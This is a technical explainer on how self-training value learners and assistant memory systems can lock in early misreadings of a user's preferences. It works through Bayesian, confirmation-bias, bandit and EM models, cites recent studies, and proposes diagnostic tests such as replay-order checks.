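# How value learners that train on their own interpretations lock in early misreadings of people

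## What a bootstrapped value learner is and how it can misread people

A value learner is a system that infers what a person or group wants from evidence such as choices, ratings, words and corrections. Engineers build them because people can rarely write down their goals in full. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two they prefer. The language models behind today's chat assistants learned much of their manner from such judgments, and many assistants now also keep notes on each user and adapt to that user.

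A bootstrapped value learner uses its current model of a person to interpret new evidence about them, then learns from its own interpretations. This saves a great deal of human effort and often works well. But an early mistake about the person can shape how the learner interprets all later evidence, including evidence that should have exposed the mistake.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set a pattern that much later work follows. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score clips so that the scores predicted these choices. A second network then trained on the task with the scores as its reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach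 a simulated robot a backflip, which would be very awkward to specify by hand.

The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to choices. If the model gives option a the score r(a) and option b the score r(b), then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. Training works backward from the choices people made, adjusting the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

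Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. This causes trouble once a learner starts labelling its own data. The formula also models every choice as a sign of what the person wants, with some random error. It has no term for being in a hurry or choosing a present for a friend.

### The loop

Bootstrapping adds a cycle to this picture:

1. Seed labels. People supply the first judgments.
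2. Initial model. The learner fits a reward model, or some other model of the person, to the seed labels.
3. Interpretation. The model labels evidence that no human has labelled, such as pairs of responses, chat logs or edits. Each such label is a pseudo-label.
4. Acceptance. A test, the acceptance rule, settles which pseudo-labels the learner will treat as evidence. The usual test is whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.
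5. Retraining. The learner trains on the seed labels together with the accepted pseudo-labels, and returns to step 3 with the new model.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 is called self-training. *SURF* (2022) applied it to agents that learn from preference comparisons, keeping only pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did the same for reward models built on language models, with a threshold of 0.8. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on one-sixteenth of the human labels in the data picked the better response 68.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Three rounds of self-training raised that to 84.2%, compared with 86.2% for a model trained on all the human labels.

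Results like this explain the method's appeal. Each human label takes somebody's attention, while a language model can produce responses to label almost without limit. The gap between labelled and unlabelled data is widest when the learner has to model one person. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the loop separately for each user. Their test on real chatbot conversations had 25 labelled comparisons per regular user and a shared pool of 3,166 unlabelled ones. Behavioural data is even easier to collect, because people click, copy and skip without having to stop and fill in a rating.

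A deployed model can even learn from conversation. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on 25 games between humans, in which one player describes abstract shapes and the other selects them. The model then played with people, interpreted their follow-up remarks as approval or disapproval, and retrained. Over six rounds its success rate rose from 31% to 82% without further labelling. Two features of the set-up made this safer. The copy of the model that interpreted the remarks stayed fixed, so its errors could not compound. The experimenters could also check whether the model was really improving, because the game has a right answer, unlike a person's taste in emails.

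Small choices in the interpretation step can make the loop harmful instead of helpful. Xu and colleagues had to judge responses one at a time, so they needed scores that were comparable across prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula does not provide such scores, because adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves its result unchanged. Training on unlabelled responses lowered accuracy for regular users by 2.9 to 6.5 points without a correction for this, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the correction.

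### A busy week

Suppose an assistant starts working for a new user during a busy week. The user only has time to write two-line emails, and the assistant infers from them that the user prefers brief answers, when in fact the user wants detail.

The emails serve as seed labels. From them, the initial model learns to score a short answer, say, two points above a long one, which by the formula means an 88% chance that the user prefers the short one. The following week, the assistant gives a short answer and the user moves on to something else. The model interprets this as a sign of satisfaction. That interpretation clears a threshold of 0.8, so it enters the training data and widens the gap between short and long answers, even though no one has asked the user what they prefer.

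Current assistants make the first of these errors. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested how five models write and use notes about their users. After a request for a two-line summary of one news article, GLM-5.3 Flash recorded a standing preference for brevity in 45% of episodes. A single stored line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers raised the share of answers missing a decision-critical item from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of the deficient answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The models wrote notes but did not retrain, so the experiment covers the misreading and its effect on answers but not the whole loop. However, users who cannot see an omission are unlikely to complain about it, so a learner that depends on complaints is unlikely to get the evidence it needs.

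Designers of assistant memory know about the problem. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, point out that existing memory systems cannot tell an instruction meant for one occasion from a standing preference. Their own system stores each belief with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and whether it still holds. The instructions for extracting preferences in *MemBubble* (2026) exclude passing states and one-off requests. Such rules should filter out a single hurried remark, but a week of short emails is harder to filter out because it looks like a stable pattern, and the emails may contain no sign that the week was unusual.

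### Three kinds of misreading

If a man scrolls through his phone until one every morning and regrets it at breakfast, his behaviour looks like strong evidence that he values scrolling. A value learner that draws this conclusion may be mistaking a habit or irrationality for a value. Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how well they pursue it, and an observer sees neither. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that any behaviour is consistent with any set of wants, given a suitable account of the person's reasoning. The man's scrolling fits a rational person who loves scrolling as well as a weak-willed one who loves sleep.

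Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner cannot work out what people want by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. One of the simplest explanations is the degenerate one that people want exactly whatever they do. Any sensible explanation also has a rival that is about as simple but reverses what people want. More observation would not help, because their argument already assumes that the observer knows the behaviour perfectly. The learner needs assumptions about how people err, and it cannot get them from the behaviour.

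Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with particular biases, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, and had a learner infer their goals. A learner that wrongly treated a systematic bias as random error could end up with worse estimates of their goals than if it had kept its initial beliefs. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias did better, even if it had the strength only roughly right. When the learner modelled the bias correctly, some irrational choices were more informative than rational ones.

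A value learner can also mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health. The short emails of the busy week are another example, because brevity was a means of saving time.

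Marklund and colleagues construct a case where a little confusion of this sort leads to the worst possible result. An agent moves between three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. The agent rarely gets out of the waiting state, and every visit to the goal sends it back there, but it can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. Suppose the learned reward wrongly assigns the stepping stone M/20. If the wait averages a hundred steps, the full trip to the goal earns about M/100 per step, while staying on the stepping stone appears to earn M/20. The agent therefore stays there forever and loses a point of true reward at every step.

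In general, let r be the true reward of a state and V its value, meaning how much future reward it leads to. Up to shifts and changes of scale, the learned reward is a mixture (1 − β)r + βV, where β measures how much the learner confuses value with reward. For any β above zero, however small, the worst result occurs if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

Standard reward learning can produce this confusion on its own. When people compare two single steps, they naturally consider where each step leads. If a learner assumes they are judging only immediate reward, it learns V instead of r, even from unlimited comparisons, as long as the comparisons link all the states. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for most real settings. But they point to an earlier experiment with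 the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level.

A bootstrapped learner most often misreads people by taking silence for consent, because silence is most of what it observes. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models a recorded action, such as copying an answer, as the product of two hidden facts: whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act. The log records an action only when both are true, so the other three combinations look identical. People copy factual answers into documents but hardly ever copy a conversational reply, however good, so an uncopied answer means something different in each setting.

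Wang and colleagues respond by estimating both hidden facts. Their method alternates between guessing and retraining, as in expectation-maximization (EM), a classical algorithm for data with missing labels. They prove that the method removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are correct, but they are not correct when the learner has already misread the user.

It is also unclear whether a user who leaves a draft unedited approves of it. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), a simulated user leaves a satisfactory draft untouched, and the main score is the total amount of editing, so an unedited draft counts as a success. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) adds a "weak user" who edits for only some preferences at a time, perhaps fixing the length and ignoring the tone. Such a user's failure to edit something doesn't prove approval,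 and an assistant that stores its own unaccepted suggestions as preferences has even less evidence. In the busy-week example, the user who moves on after a short answer may be content, or may have given up and looked elsewhere.

### Noise, misreading, lock-in and drift

Random label noise is the mildest of these problems. People click the wrong button or judge carelessly, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. These errors have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. Xu and colleagues flipped a fifth of their labels at random, and self-training still improved accuracy, by 3.2 points when the unlabelled responses came from familiar sources.

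A misreading is a systematic error about what someone wants. The short emails all suggest the same wrong conclusion, and a second busy week would only make the assistant more confident in it. An improving average can hide such an error. When He and colleagues also ran their loop on a smaller model, Gemma 2B, its average on RewardBench rose by ten points over three rounds, but its score on one category of difficult chat questions stayed near 36%, well below chance. They attribute this to conflicting biases about length, because one chat category favours long responses and the other favours short ones. Training the small model on all the human labels left it at 37.5% in the difficult category, so self-training did not cause the error, though it failed to remove it.

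A learner is locked in when collecting more of the same kind of evidence no longer corrects its misreading. After the first week, the assistant is not yet locked in, because it could still recover if it occasionally offered a long answer and recorded that the user read to the end. Once it offers only short answers and counts each silence as approval, it is locked in, because ordinary use produces no evidence that would correct the misreading.

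Drift occurs when a learner's interpretations move further, over successive rounds, from what people would say if asked again. For example, the assistant's answers might shrink from a page to a paragraph to a line. Drift and lock-in can occur together or separately. An assistant that has given this user three-sentence answers for a year is locked in but has not drifted, so a monitor that checks only for change will not flag it.

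Anyone who builds or evaluates a bootstrapped value learner faces three questions. The first is whether the early data determine the result, so that a quieter first week would have produced a lastingly different picture of the same user. The second is how the builder could tell that the learner had misread the user. The learner's own confidence is a poor guide because, as *SURF* notes, training on pseudo-labels itself pushes a model towards more confident predictions. The third is what would correct the error, given that the user has been providing evidence all along and the learner has been interpreting it as agreement.

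## Finding the step where a wrong first reading confirms itself

It can be reasonable to use existing beliefs to interpret new evidence. A doctor who knows that flu is going round is right to read a cough differently in January than in July. The busy-week assistant locks in its early misreading, whereas an ideal Bayesian learner, which also relies on its existing beliefs, does not. The difference lies in how a learner reads evidence, what it stores, or how it acts. A builder has to know which, because fixing one does not fix the others.

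### Why a sound Bayesian learner does not confirm itself

Suppose the assistant is weighing two accounts of its user, who either wants detail or wants brevity. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the accounts by one ratio for each new observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | wants detail) / P(observation | wants brevity)

If each observation points to the true account 70% of the time, one that favours detail multiplies the odds of detail over brevity by 7/3, and one that favours brevity multiplies them by 3/7. Starting from even odds, a misleading first observation leaves the learner 30% confident in the truth, and two accurate ones then raise that to 70%. The learner would also end at 70% if the misleading observation came last, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. Each observation supplies one factor, so it counts once. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields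 Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses this kind of learner as its standard of correctness. Its learner is an assistant that watches a user pick a favourite flight in each round and updates its probabilities over the user's possible preferences.

The old belief enters the formula only once, as the old odds, and doesn't affect the ratio. This lets the ideal learner handle even silence correctly. Suppose 90% of people who like short answers and 80% of people who want detail would let a short answer pass without comment. Each silence then multiplies the odds in favour of brevity by 9/8, and each complaint halves them. A user who wants detail complains about one short answer in five on average, so every five answers multiply the odds by about (9/8)⁴ × 1/2, or 0.8. The belief therefore moves slowly towards the truth, even though most of the observations favour brevity.

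All of this requires a correct model of the evidence. A Bayesian learner that assumes hurried emails reflect the writer's taste will still go wrong, whatever order the emails arrive in. But its error then comes from a wrong assumption about emails, not from its own earlier conclusion.

### Reading new evidence to fit the old belief

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a learner whose current belief affects how it reads new signals. The learner starts undecided between two hypotheses. Whenever a signal contradicts the hypothesis it currently favours, the learner has a fixed chance of misreading that signal as support. It then applies Bayes' rule correctly to the signals as it has read them.

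Take signals that are right with probability 0.7 and a misreading rate of 0.5. The learner's belief depends only on its lead: the number of signals it has read as pointing to the truth, minus the number it has read as pointing away. The lead moves up or down by one each time, so it is a random walk, with different odds on each side of zero:

- At zero the learner has no favourite and reads correctly. The lead rises with probability 0.7.
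- Above zero it favours the truth. It misreads half of the misleading signals as support, so the lead rises with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.
- Below zero it favours the error. It misreads half of the good signals, so the lead rises with probability only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and falls with probability 0.65.

Below zero, the walk tends to move further from the truth. In general, this happens when θ(1 − q) is less than 1/2, where θ is the probability that a signal is right and q is the misreading rate. Equivalently, q must exceed 1 − 1/(2θ), which is about 0.29 for θ = 0.7.

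To find the chance of permanent error, consider a random walk one step from zero that steps back with probability u and away with a larger probability v. Let h be the chance that it ever returns to zero. It either steps back, or steps away and must then return two steps, so h = u + vh². Since v is larger than u, the solution is h = u/v. A learner with a lead of −1 therefore returns to indecision with probability 0.35/0.65, or 54%, and has a 46% chance of never returning. A learner with a lead of +1 returns with probability 0.15/0.85, or 18%.

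Let w be the chance of permanent error from the start. A wrong first signal comes with probability 0.3 and a right one with probability 0.7, which gives

w = 0.3 × (0.46 + 0.54w) + 0.7 × 0.18w

and so w is about 0.19. After a wrong first signal the chance is 57%, and after a right one it is 3%. One observation, no more reliable than any of the thousands that follow, changes the risk nearly twentyfold.

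The learner's confidence can't be used to detect an error, because every run ends close to certainty, including the 19% that end with the wrong reading. The chance of permanent error rises steeply just above the threshold, from about 2% at a misreading rate of 0.3 to 13% at 0.4. It reaches 30% at a rate of 1, where the first signal determines the outcome. Below the threshold the learner always recovers eventually, but recovery can be slow. At a rate of 0.25, it needs 20 further signals on average to get back to even after one wrong start, compared with 2.5 for an unbiased reader. The report later uses the same arithmetic to calculate how much outside evidence would break the lock-in.

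Rabin and Schrag assume a misreading rate without explaining where it comes from. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) offers one mechanism, in which evidence against a strong belief lowers the learner's trust in the source, so the learner discounts the evidence. This can seem reasonable to the learner. In an assistant, the mechanism may be cruder. If the prompt used to interpret a remark also contains the note "prefers brief answers", the assistant can easily read "could you expand on the second point?" as a question about the second point rather than a complaint that the answer was too short.

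An acceptance rule can have a similar effect by dropping contrary signals instead of reversing them. Dropping a signal is less dangerous than reversing it. If signals are right 70% of the time, permanent error becomes possible only when the learner drops more than 57% of the contrary ones, because the misleading signals then outnumber the good ones it keeps.

Biased reading makes a learner's confidence drift in a predictable direction. A Bayesian learner cannot expect its confidence to rise or fall on average, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident today. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Suppose a learner has seen one signal and is 70% confident. If it reads the next signal correctly, its confidence has a 58% chance of rising to 84% and a 42% chance of falling back to 50%, which average out to 70%. If it misreads half of all contrary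 signals as support for its belief, the chances become 79% and 21%, and the average is 77%, so an observer could predict the rise before the signal arrived.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Martingale Score*. They had a judge model rate the belief expressed at successive steps of another model's reasoning, then regressed the change in belief on the starting belief. A sound reasoner would have a slope of zero, and a positive slope means that beliefs harden. With step-by-step reasoning, six models from 2024 and 2025 had positive slopes in 51 of 54 set-ups. The average slope was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView. With a slope of 0.1, the gap between a belief starting at 0.8 and one starting at 0.2 widens by 0.06 at every step. Asking the models to think critically only lowered the overall average from 0.075 to 0.072.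 The models were mostly reasoning alone, without feedback from a person, so these slopes can't be used to estimate how often a value learner misreads people. But the result for opinions is worrying, because a person's values are more like a contested opinion than an election result.

### Keeping the interpretation and discarding the evidence

A learner can read every clear signal correctly and still lock in an early misreading if it guesses what the ambiguous signals mean and remembers only its guesses. In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) study a learner that sees three kinds of signal: *a* supports hypothesis A, *b* supports hypothesis B, and *ab* is ambiguous. The learner interprets each *ab* as support for whichever hypothesis it currently thinks is more likely, stores it as an *a* or a *b*, and forgets that it was ambiguous.

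In their worked example, A is true and clear signals are right two-thirds of the time, so each clear signal doubles or halves the odds on A. Over twelve periods, a learner receives three clear signals for A, two for B, five ambiguous signals and two blanks. The table shows the beliefs that two learners, one initially leaning towards A and the other towards B, would reach after this sequence with and without the raw signals.

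| Initial belief in A | Final belief, keeping raw signals | Final belief, keeping only interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 40% | 2% |

Keeping the raw signals matters because an ambiguous signal is equally likely under both hypotheses. Its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so a learner that stores it as ambiguous leaves the odds unchanged. Both learners then move towards the truth and would reach it with enough data. If a learner instead stores the signal as an *a*, the signal doubles the odds, and nothing in memory shows that the doubling came from the learner's own opinion.

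The threshold for permanent error is the same as for biased reading. If clear signals are right with probability p, lock-in becomes possible when the ambiguous share exceeds (p − 1/2)/p, or equivalently 1 − 1/(2p). When clear signals are right 70% of the time, this threshold is about 29%. Most of what an assistant observes is silence, so the ambiguous share of a real log could easily be higher.

Fryer and colleagues also consider evidence that comes in degrees, such as a rating or a score. The learner first pulls each new signal towards its current belief, then averages the result into that belief, so the old belief counts twice. When the initial belief is as uncertain as a single signal, it permanently keeps half of the total weight. The first ten signals share another 42%, which leaves 8% for all later signals. A correct Bayesian learner would weight the initial belief and every signal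 equally, so the influence of each would fade as evidence came in. People seem to do something similar to the biased learner. In an online experiment with 608 participants, prior beliefs predicted how people interpreted the same research summaries on climate change and the death penalty, and over half of the participants moved further from the average view on at least one topic.

An assistant has to guess what people mean because it must reply before it can be certain. Fryer and colleagues find that following the current belief is close to optimal for a learner that cares mostly about the near future. A patient learner does better to classify ambiguous signals by coin flip for a while before relying on its belief. Software that can keep the raw record does not have to choose between these approaches. It can guess that a silence meant approval when it picks the next answer, as long as it records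 only that the person was silent. Keeping raw records does not help, however, if the learner later reinterprets them all with the same biased model and trains on the result.

A language model's memory can lose the strength of a belief as well as its origin. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and measured how many of them carried as much weight as the models' earlier belief. The correct number is 64 in both cases. The models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the count the weight of 9 to 151, and the largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. When a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, the weight was between 58 and 67 for both forms. An assistant's note that its user prefers brief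 answers usually doesn't record how many observations support it. It could rest on one email or sixty, so the next model to read it has to guess how much contrary evidence should overturn it.

A model can also treat its own stored interpretations as new evidence. It writes a note, a summary quotes the note, and a later prompt includes both. Engineers who combine sensor reports call this data incest. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested two small models that they had trained on examples with correct Bayesian answers. Eight rounds of passing along the same observation still shifted the models' log-odds by about one unit, enough to turn a 50% belief into 73%. Training on matched cases, in which only the origin of a report differed, reduced the shift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new observations. The prompts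 stated which report came from which. Without such labels, a model has little information about whether reports share a source, and *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrases of one document often persuaded models nearly as well as separate documents did.

### Acting so that contrary evidence never appears

A learner that reads every signal correctly, stores it in full and applies Bayes' rule without error can still lock in an early wrong view of a person, because its own choices determine which signals exist.

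A greedy learner always picks the option it currently rates highest. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between a known option that succeeds half the time and an untried one whose true success rate is 70%. It starts with a uniform prior, so it considers every success rate for the untried option equally likely. After s successes in n tries, its estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/2 before the first try. Suppose also that it breaks ties in favor of the untried option, so it tries that one first. If that try fails, as it does in 30% of runs, the estimate drops to 1/3, below the known option's 1/2, and the learner never tries the new option again.

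Other runs abandon the better option later. The estimate falls below 1/2 as soon as failures outnumber successes. Successes minus failures is again a random walk, and the chance that it ever drops one step below its starting point is 0.3/0.7, so 43% of all runs abandon the better option for good. An assistant might likewise stop giving detailed answers because the user happened to receive one on a bad afternoon.

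Rothschild (1974) studied this problem in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, using a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and learns only from sales at the prices they try. Even a seller who follows the best long-run policy may never learn the true relationship. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the analysis to a much broader class of problems and showed that beliefs converge under general conditions, but not always to the truth. Experimenting gives up some reward now for benefits that come only later, so a learner that discounts the future may rationally stop early. A better planner therefore may not remove the problem. If its objective puts little value on learning about the user, it will choose to leave some users misread.

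A learner can also keep collecting data and learn nothing from it. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example with two possible demand curves. Under one, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p, and under the other it is 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both give a 50% chance, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the odds between the curves. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who always picks the price with the best immediate prospects can drift towards such a point and stay there. A seller who keeps a minimum distance from uninformative prices learns which curve is true exponentially fast. Similarly, if every kind of user tolerated medium-length answers equally well, the assistant would learn nothing about which kind of user it had by giving them.

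A longer trial period does not reliably prevent a learner from locking in a misreading. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports from earlier work that greedy learners fail with substantial probability even when they start with many samples of each option, and that modest optimism does not prevent this. The main exception is when circumstances vary from round to round and rewards depend on them linearly, because the variation can lead a greedy learner to try different options without planning to explore. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that permanent failure is possible when there is a decoy. A decoy is a false account of the world in which an inferior option is the best one, and which correctly predicts that option's results. "This user likes short answers" is a decoy if a user who wants detail would respond to short answers with the same silence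 as a user who likes them.

### Locating the fault in a real pipeline

Diagnosis requires a log that most pipelines do not keep by default. For each piece of evidence, the log should record the raw event, what the learner had shown the user just before the event, the learner's belief at the time, the interpretation it chose, the model version that chose it, and an identifier that stays with the event through every summary and copy.

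A builder can test for biased reading by giving the same raw event to two copies of the learner that differ only in what they believe about the user. One has the note "prefers brief answers" and the other "prefers detailed answers". The copies may reach different conclusions about the user, but they should agree on how strongly the event favours one belief over the other. If the correct readings of some events are known, the builder can also compare the learner's accuracy on events that support its current belief with its accuracy on events that contradict it. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for revising conclusions when new information arrives, calls the difference in accuracy the BiasGap. The error rate on contradicting events estimates Rabin and Schrag's q, which the builder can compare with the threshold of 1 − 1/(2θ). If no correct readings are known, the builder can fall back on the regression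 of belief changes on starting beliefs.

Storage needs different checks. In Huang and colleagues' test cases, which apply directly here, adding a paraphrase of an event already on file should leave the belief unchanged, and adding a new event should move it by the same amount whether or not paraphrases came before. Rebuilding the belief from the raw log and comparing it with the one in memory is also useful. Two beliefs that agree today may still differ in strength, so the comparison should include giving both the same batch of contrary events, as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

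The replay-order test checks the whole loop at once. It relies on the fact that order makes no difference to a sound learner with a fixed target. Fryer and colleagues' twelve signals show how much it can reveal. Start a learner at 60% belief in A and give it the original order, which opens with an *a*. If it keeps only interpretations, it ends at 99%. Move the two *b* signals to the front and the three *a* signals to the end, and it finishes at 9%. A learner that keeps the raw signals reaches 75% both times. In a pipeline the test runs as follows:

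1. Reset the learner to its initial state, including weights, notes and summaries.
2. Replay the logged events in their original order through interpretation, acceptance and retraining. Do this several times with different random seeds, to see how much the outcome varies by chance.
3. Replay the same events in several other orders. Include one that puts the events least favourable to the current belief first. Shuffling examples within a training batch is not enough, because the learner must interpret the events in the new order.
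4. Compare the final beliefs on a fixed set of questions about the user. If they vary more between orders than between seeds, order is affecting the outcome.
5. If so, repeat the test with a frozen copy of the initial model doing all the interpreting, as Chen and colleagues did in their shape game. If the differences between orders disappear, the learner's changing belief was steering its reading. If they remain, the cause is in storage or retraining.

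Language models complicate step 5 because many are sensitive to order for reasons unrelated to the loop. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence at different positions among neutral filler, and four of the models tested changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a conventional statistical model reached the same final state from the same observations in any order, while a language model did not. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presented identical histories either in one prompt or turn by turn. The smallest models' beliefs followed visibly different paths in the two formats, and the gap shrank in larger models. A builder should therefore run the frozen copy on the same shuffled prompts without retraining, and subtract any order effect that appears.

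Order can also carry real information. If the user wanted brevity in spring and detail by autumn, a good learner should give different answers when the two periods are swapped. *HorizonBench* (2026) found that all 25 models it tested did worse on preferences that had changed than on stable ones, so learners should not ignore order altogether. The remedy is to shuffle events only within periods when the preference was probably stable, or to keep their original dates and tell the learner to use them.

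A learner that passes the replay test may still lock in a misreading through the actions it chooses. The test only reorders an existing log, and a log of short answers contains no reactions to long ones. To check for this problem, the builder can sample the learner's recent actions and estimate how likely the user's response to each would be if the current belief were true, and how likely if its most plausible rival were. If the two probabilities are nearly equal for almost every action, more of the same data will not show which belief is right. The builder can then simulate users whose true preference contradicts the learner's starting belief, run the full loop with the learner choosing its own actions, and count how many users it ever reads correctly. For the greedy learner above, this simulation would show 43% of users permanently losing the better option, even though every entry in their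 logs is accurate.

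## Choosing a starting point and telling when it decides the outcome

A quieter first week would have made a lasting difference only if the learner could settle into more than one solution and the changed starting point led it to a different one. The theory is clearest for expectation-maximization (EM), which follows the same cycle as a bootstrapped value learner.

### How EM works and where it can stop

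Suppose the assistant converts the time a user spends on each answer into a score x, where zero is the average time. Half of the answers satisfy the user and half disappoint. Scores average +1 for satisfying answers and −1 for disappointing ones. Each group follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two overlap. The assistant has the scores but doesn't know which answers satisfied the user. It estimates a single number, m, the average score of a satisfying answer, and assumes that disappointing answers average −m.

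Each round of EM has two steps:

1. The E-step (expectation) uses the current m to estimate how likely each answer is to have satisfied the user. For an answer with score x, this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2mx)).
2. The M-step (maximization) re-estimates m from those probabilities. It averages all the scores, with a weight of +1 for an answer that certainly satisfied the user, −1 for one that certainly did not, and something in between for the rest.

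The weight works out as tanh(mx), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. With unlimited data, one round therefore turns m into

m′ = E[x tanh(mx)]

where E stands for the average over all answers. From a start of 0.1, the estimate goes to 0.20, 0.37, 0.62, 0.84 and 0.95, and approaches the true value of 1. An answer with a score of 2 has a 60% chance of being satisfying by the first estimate and a 98% chance by the last. Self-training usually rounds such probabilities to a plain yes or no. In this example it would jump from any positive start to 1.17 in one round, which is too high because it treats doubtful cases as certain.

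No round of EM can make the model fit the data worse. The usual measure of fit is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data according to the model. Let L be its logarithm. The E-step in effect constructs a simpler function, B, which never exceeds L and equals it at the current parameters. The M-step then moves to the highest point of B. It follows that

L(new) ≥ B(new) ≥ B(old) = L(old)

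EM never lowers the likelihood from one step to the next, but it may stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest. *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm* (Wu, 1983) proved that under fairly general conditions EM can only settle at stationary points of the likelihood, where the slope is zero. If the likelihood has a single peak and is smooth enough, EM reaches that peak from any starting point. Otherwise, the result can depend on where EM starts.

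The guarantee assumes a fixed set of data. An assistant changes its data by choosing what to show the user, and an acceptance rule changes it by discarding some of it. A rising likelihood also means only that the model fits the scores better, and the model could still be wrong about which answers satisfied the user.

### Equally good readings with opposite meanings

If the assistant starts from −0.1 instead of 0.1, every estimate is the mirror image of the one above, and m approaches −1. The assistant then treats long stays as a sign that the user is struggling and quick exits as a sign that the answer helped. If it labels each answer with the more probable verdict, it is right 16% of the time, compared with 84% for a positive start. Both solutions have the same likelihood because swapping m and −m leaves the predicted spread of scores unchanged. The assistant can therefore tell from the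 data that there are two groups of answers, but not which group satisfied users.

More data of the same kind would not help. Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2016) proved in *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* that the starting point decides the outcome even with unlimited data, however many measurements each answer has. With several measurements per answer, the start and the truth are both directions in space. EM finds the truth if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, and the exact reverse of the truth if it is more. At exactly 90 degrees it ends at zero, where it cannot tell the groups apart. A random start therefore has an even chance of leading to the truth, but any start even slightly closer to the truth than to its reverse will reach it.

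A few seed labels can be enough to get the direction of a preference right, and the assistant can then learn the rest from unlabelled data. Suppose each label is right 84% of the time and the errors are independent. One label picks the right direction 84% of the time, a majority of three 93%, and a majority of five 97%. But a user has many preferences, and the assistant can get the direction of any of them wrong. With ten separate preferences and five labels for each, it would start with at least one preference backwards for 27% of users.

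Knowing how often each group occurs can replace the labels. *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (Weinberger and Bresler, 2021) studies two groups of known, unequal size. Suppose the assistant knows that 70% of its answers satisfy the user. The average score is then +0.4, which points towards the larger group. If EM starts from zero, it moves to 0.16 in the first round and converges to the truth. If it starts on the wrong side, it may still get stuck at a false solution.

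This uses an assumption about the user in place of evidence. If the assistant assumes it satisfies the user 70% of the time but actually does so only 30% of the time, the average score is −0.4. Starting from zero again, EM moves to −0.16 and converges to the reversed reading, which fits the data perfectly. A designer who treats most silences as approval makes the same kind of assumption.

### Solutions that fit worse but still hold the learner

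With three or more groups, EM can also settle on a solution that fits worse than the best one. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three equally large groups on a line, two fairly close together and one far away. If one estimated centre starts between the two close groups and the other two start on the distant group, EM leaves them roughly there, because the two centres on the distant group are too far away to be assigned any of the data that the first centre fits badly. If a company's assistant used EM to sort users into three types and estimate what the average user of each type wants, it could give people who want brief answers and people who want detailed ones a shared profile that suits neither, and give a third type two nearly identical profiles.

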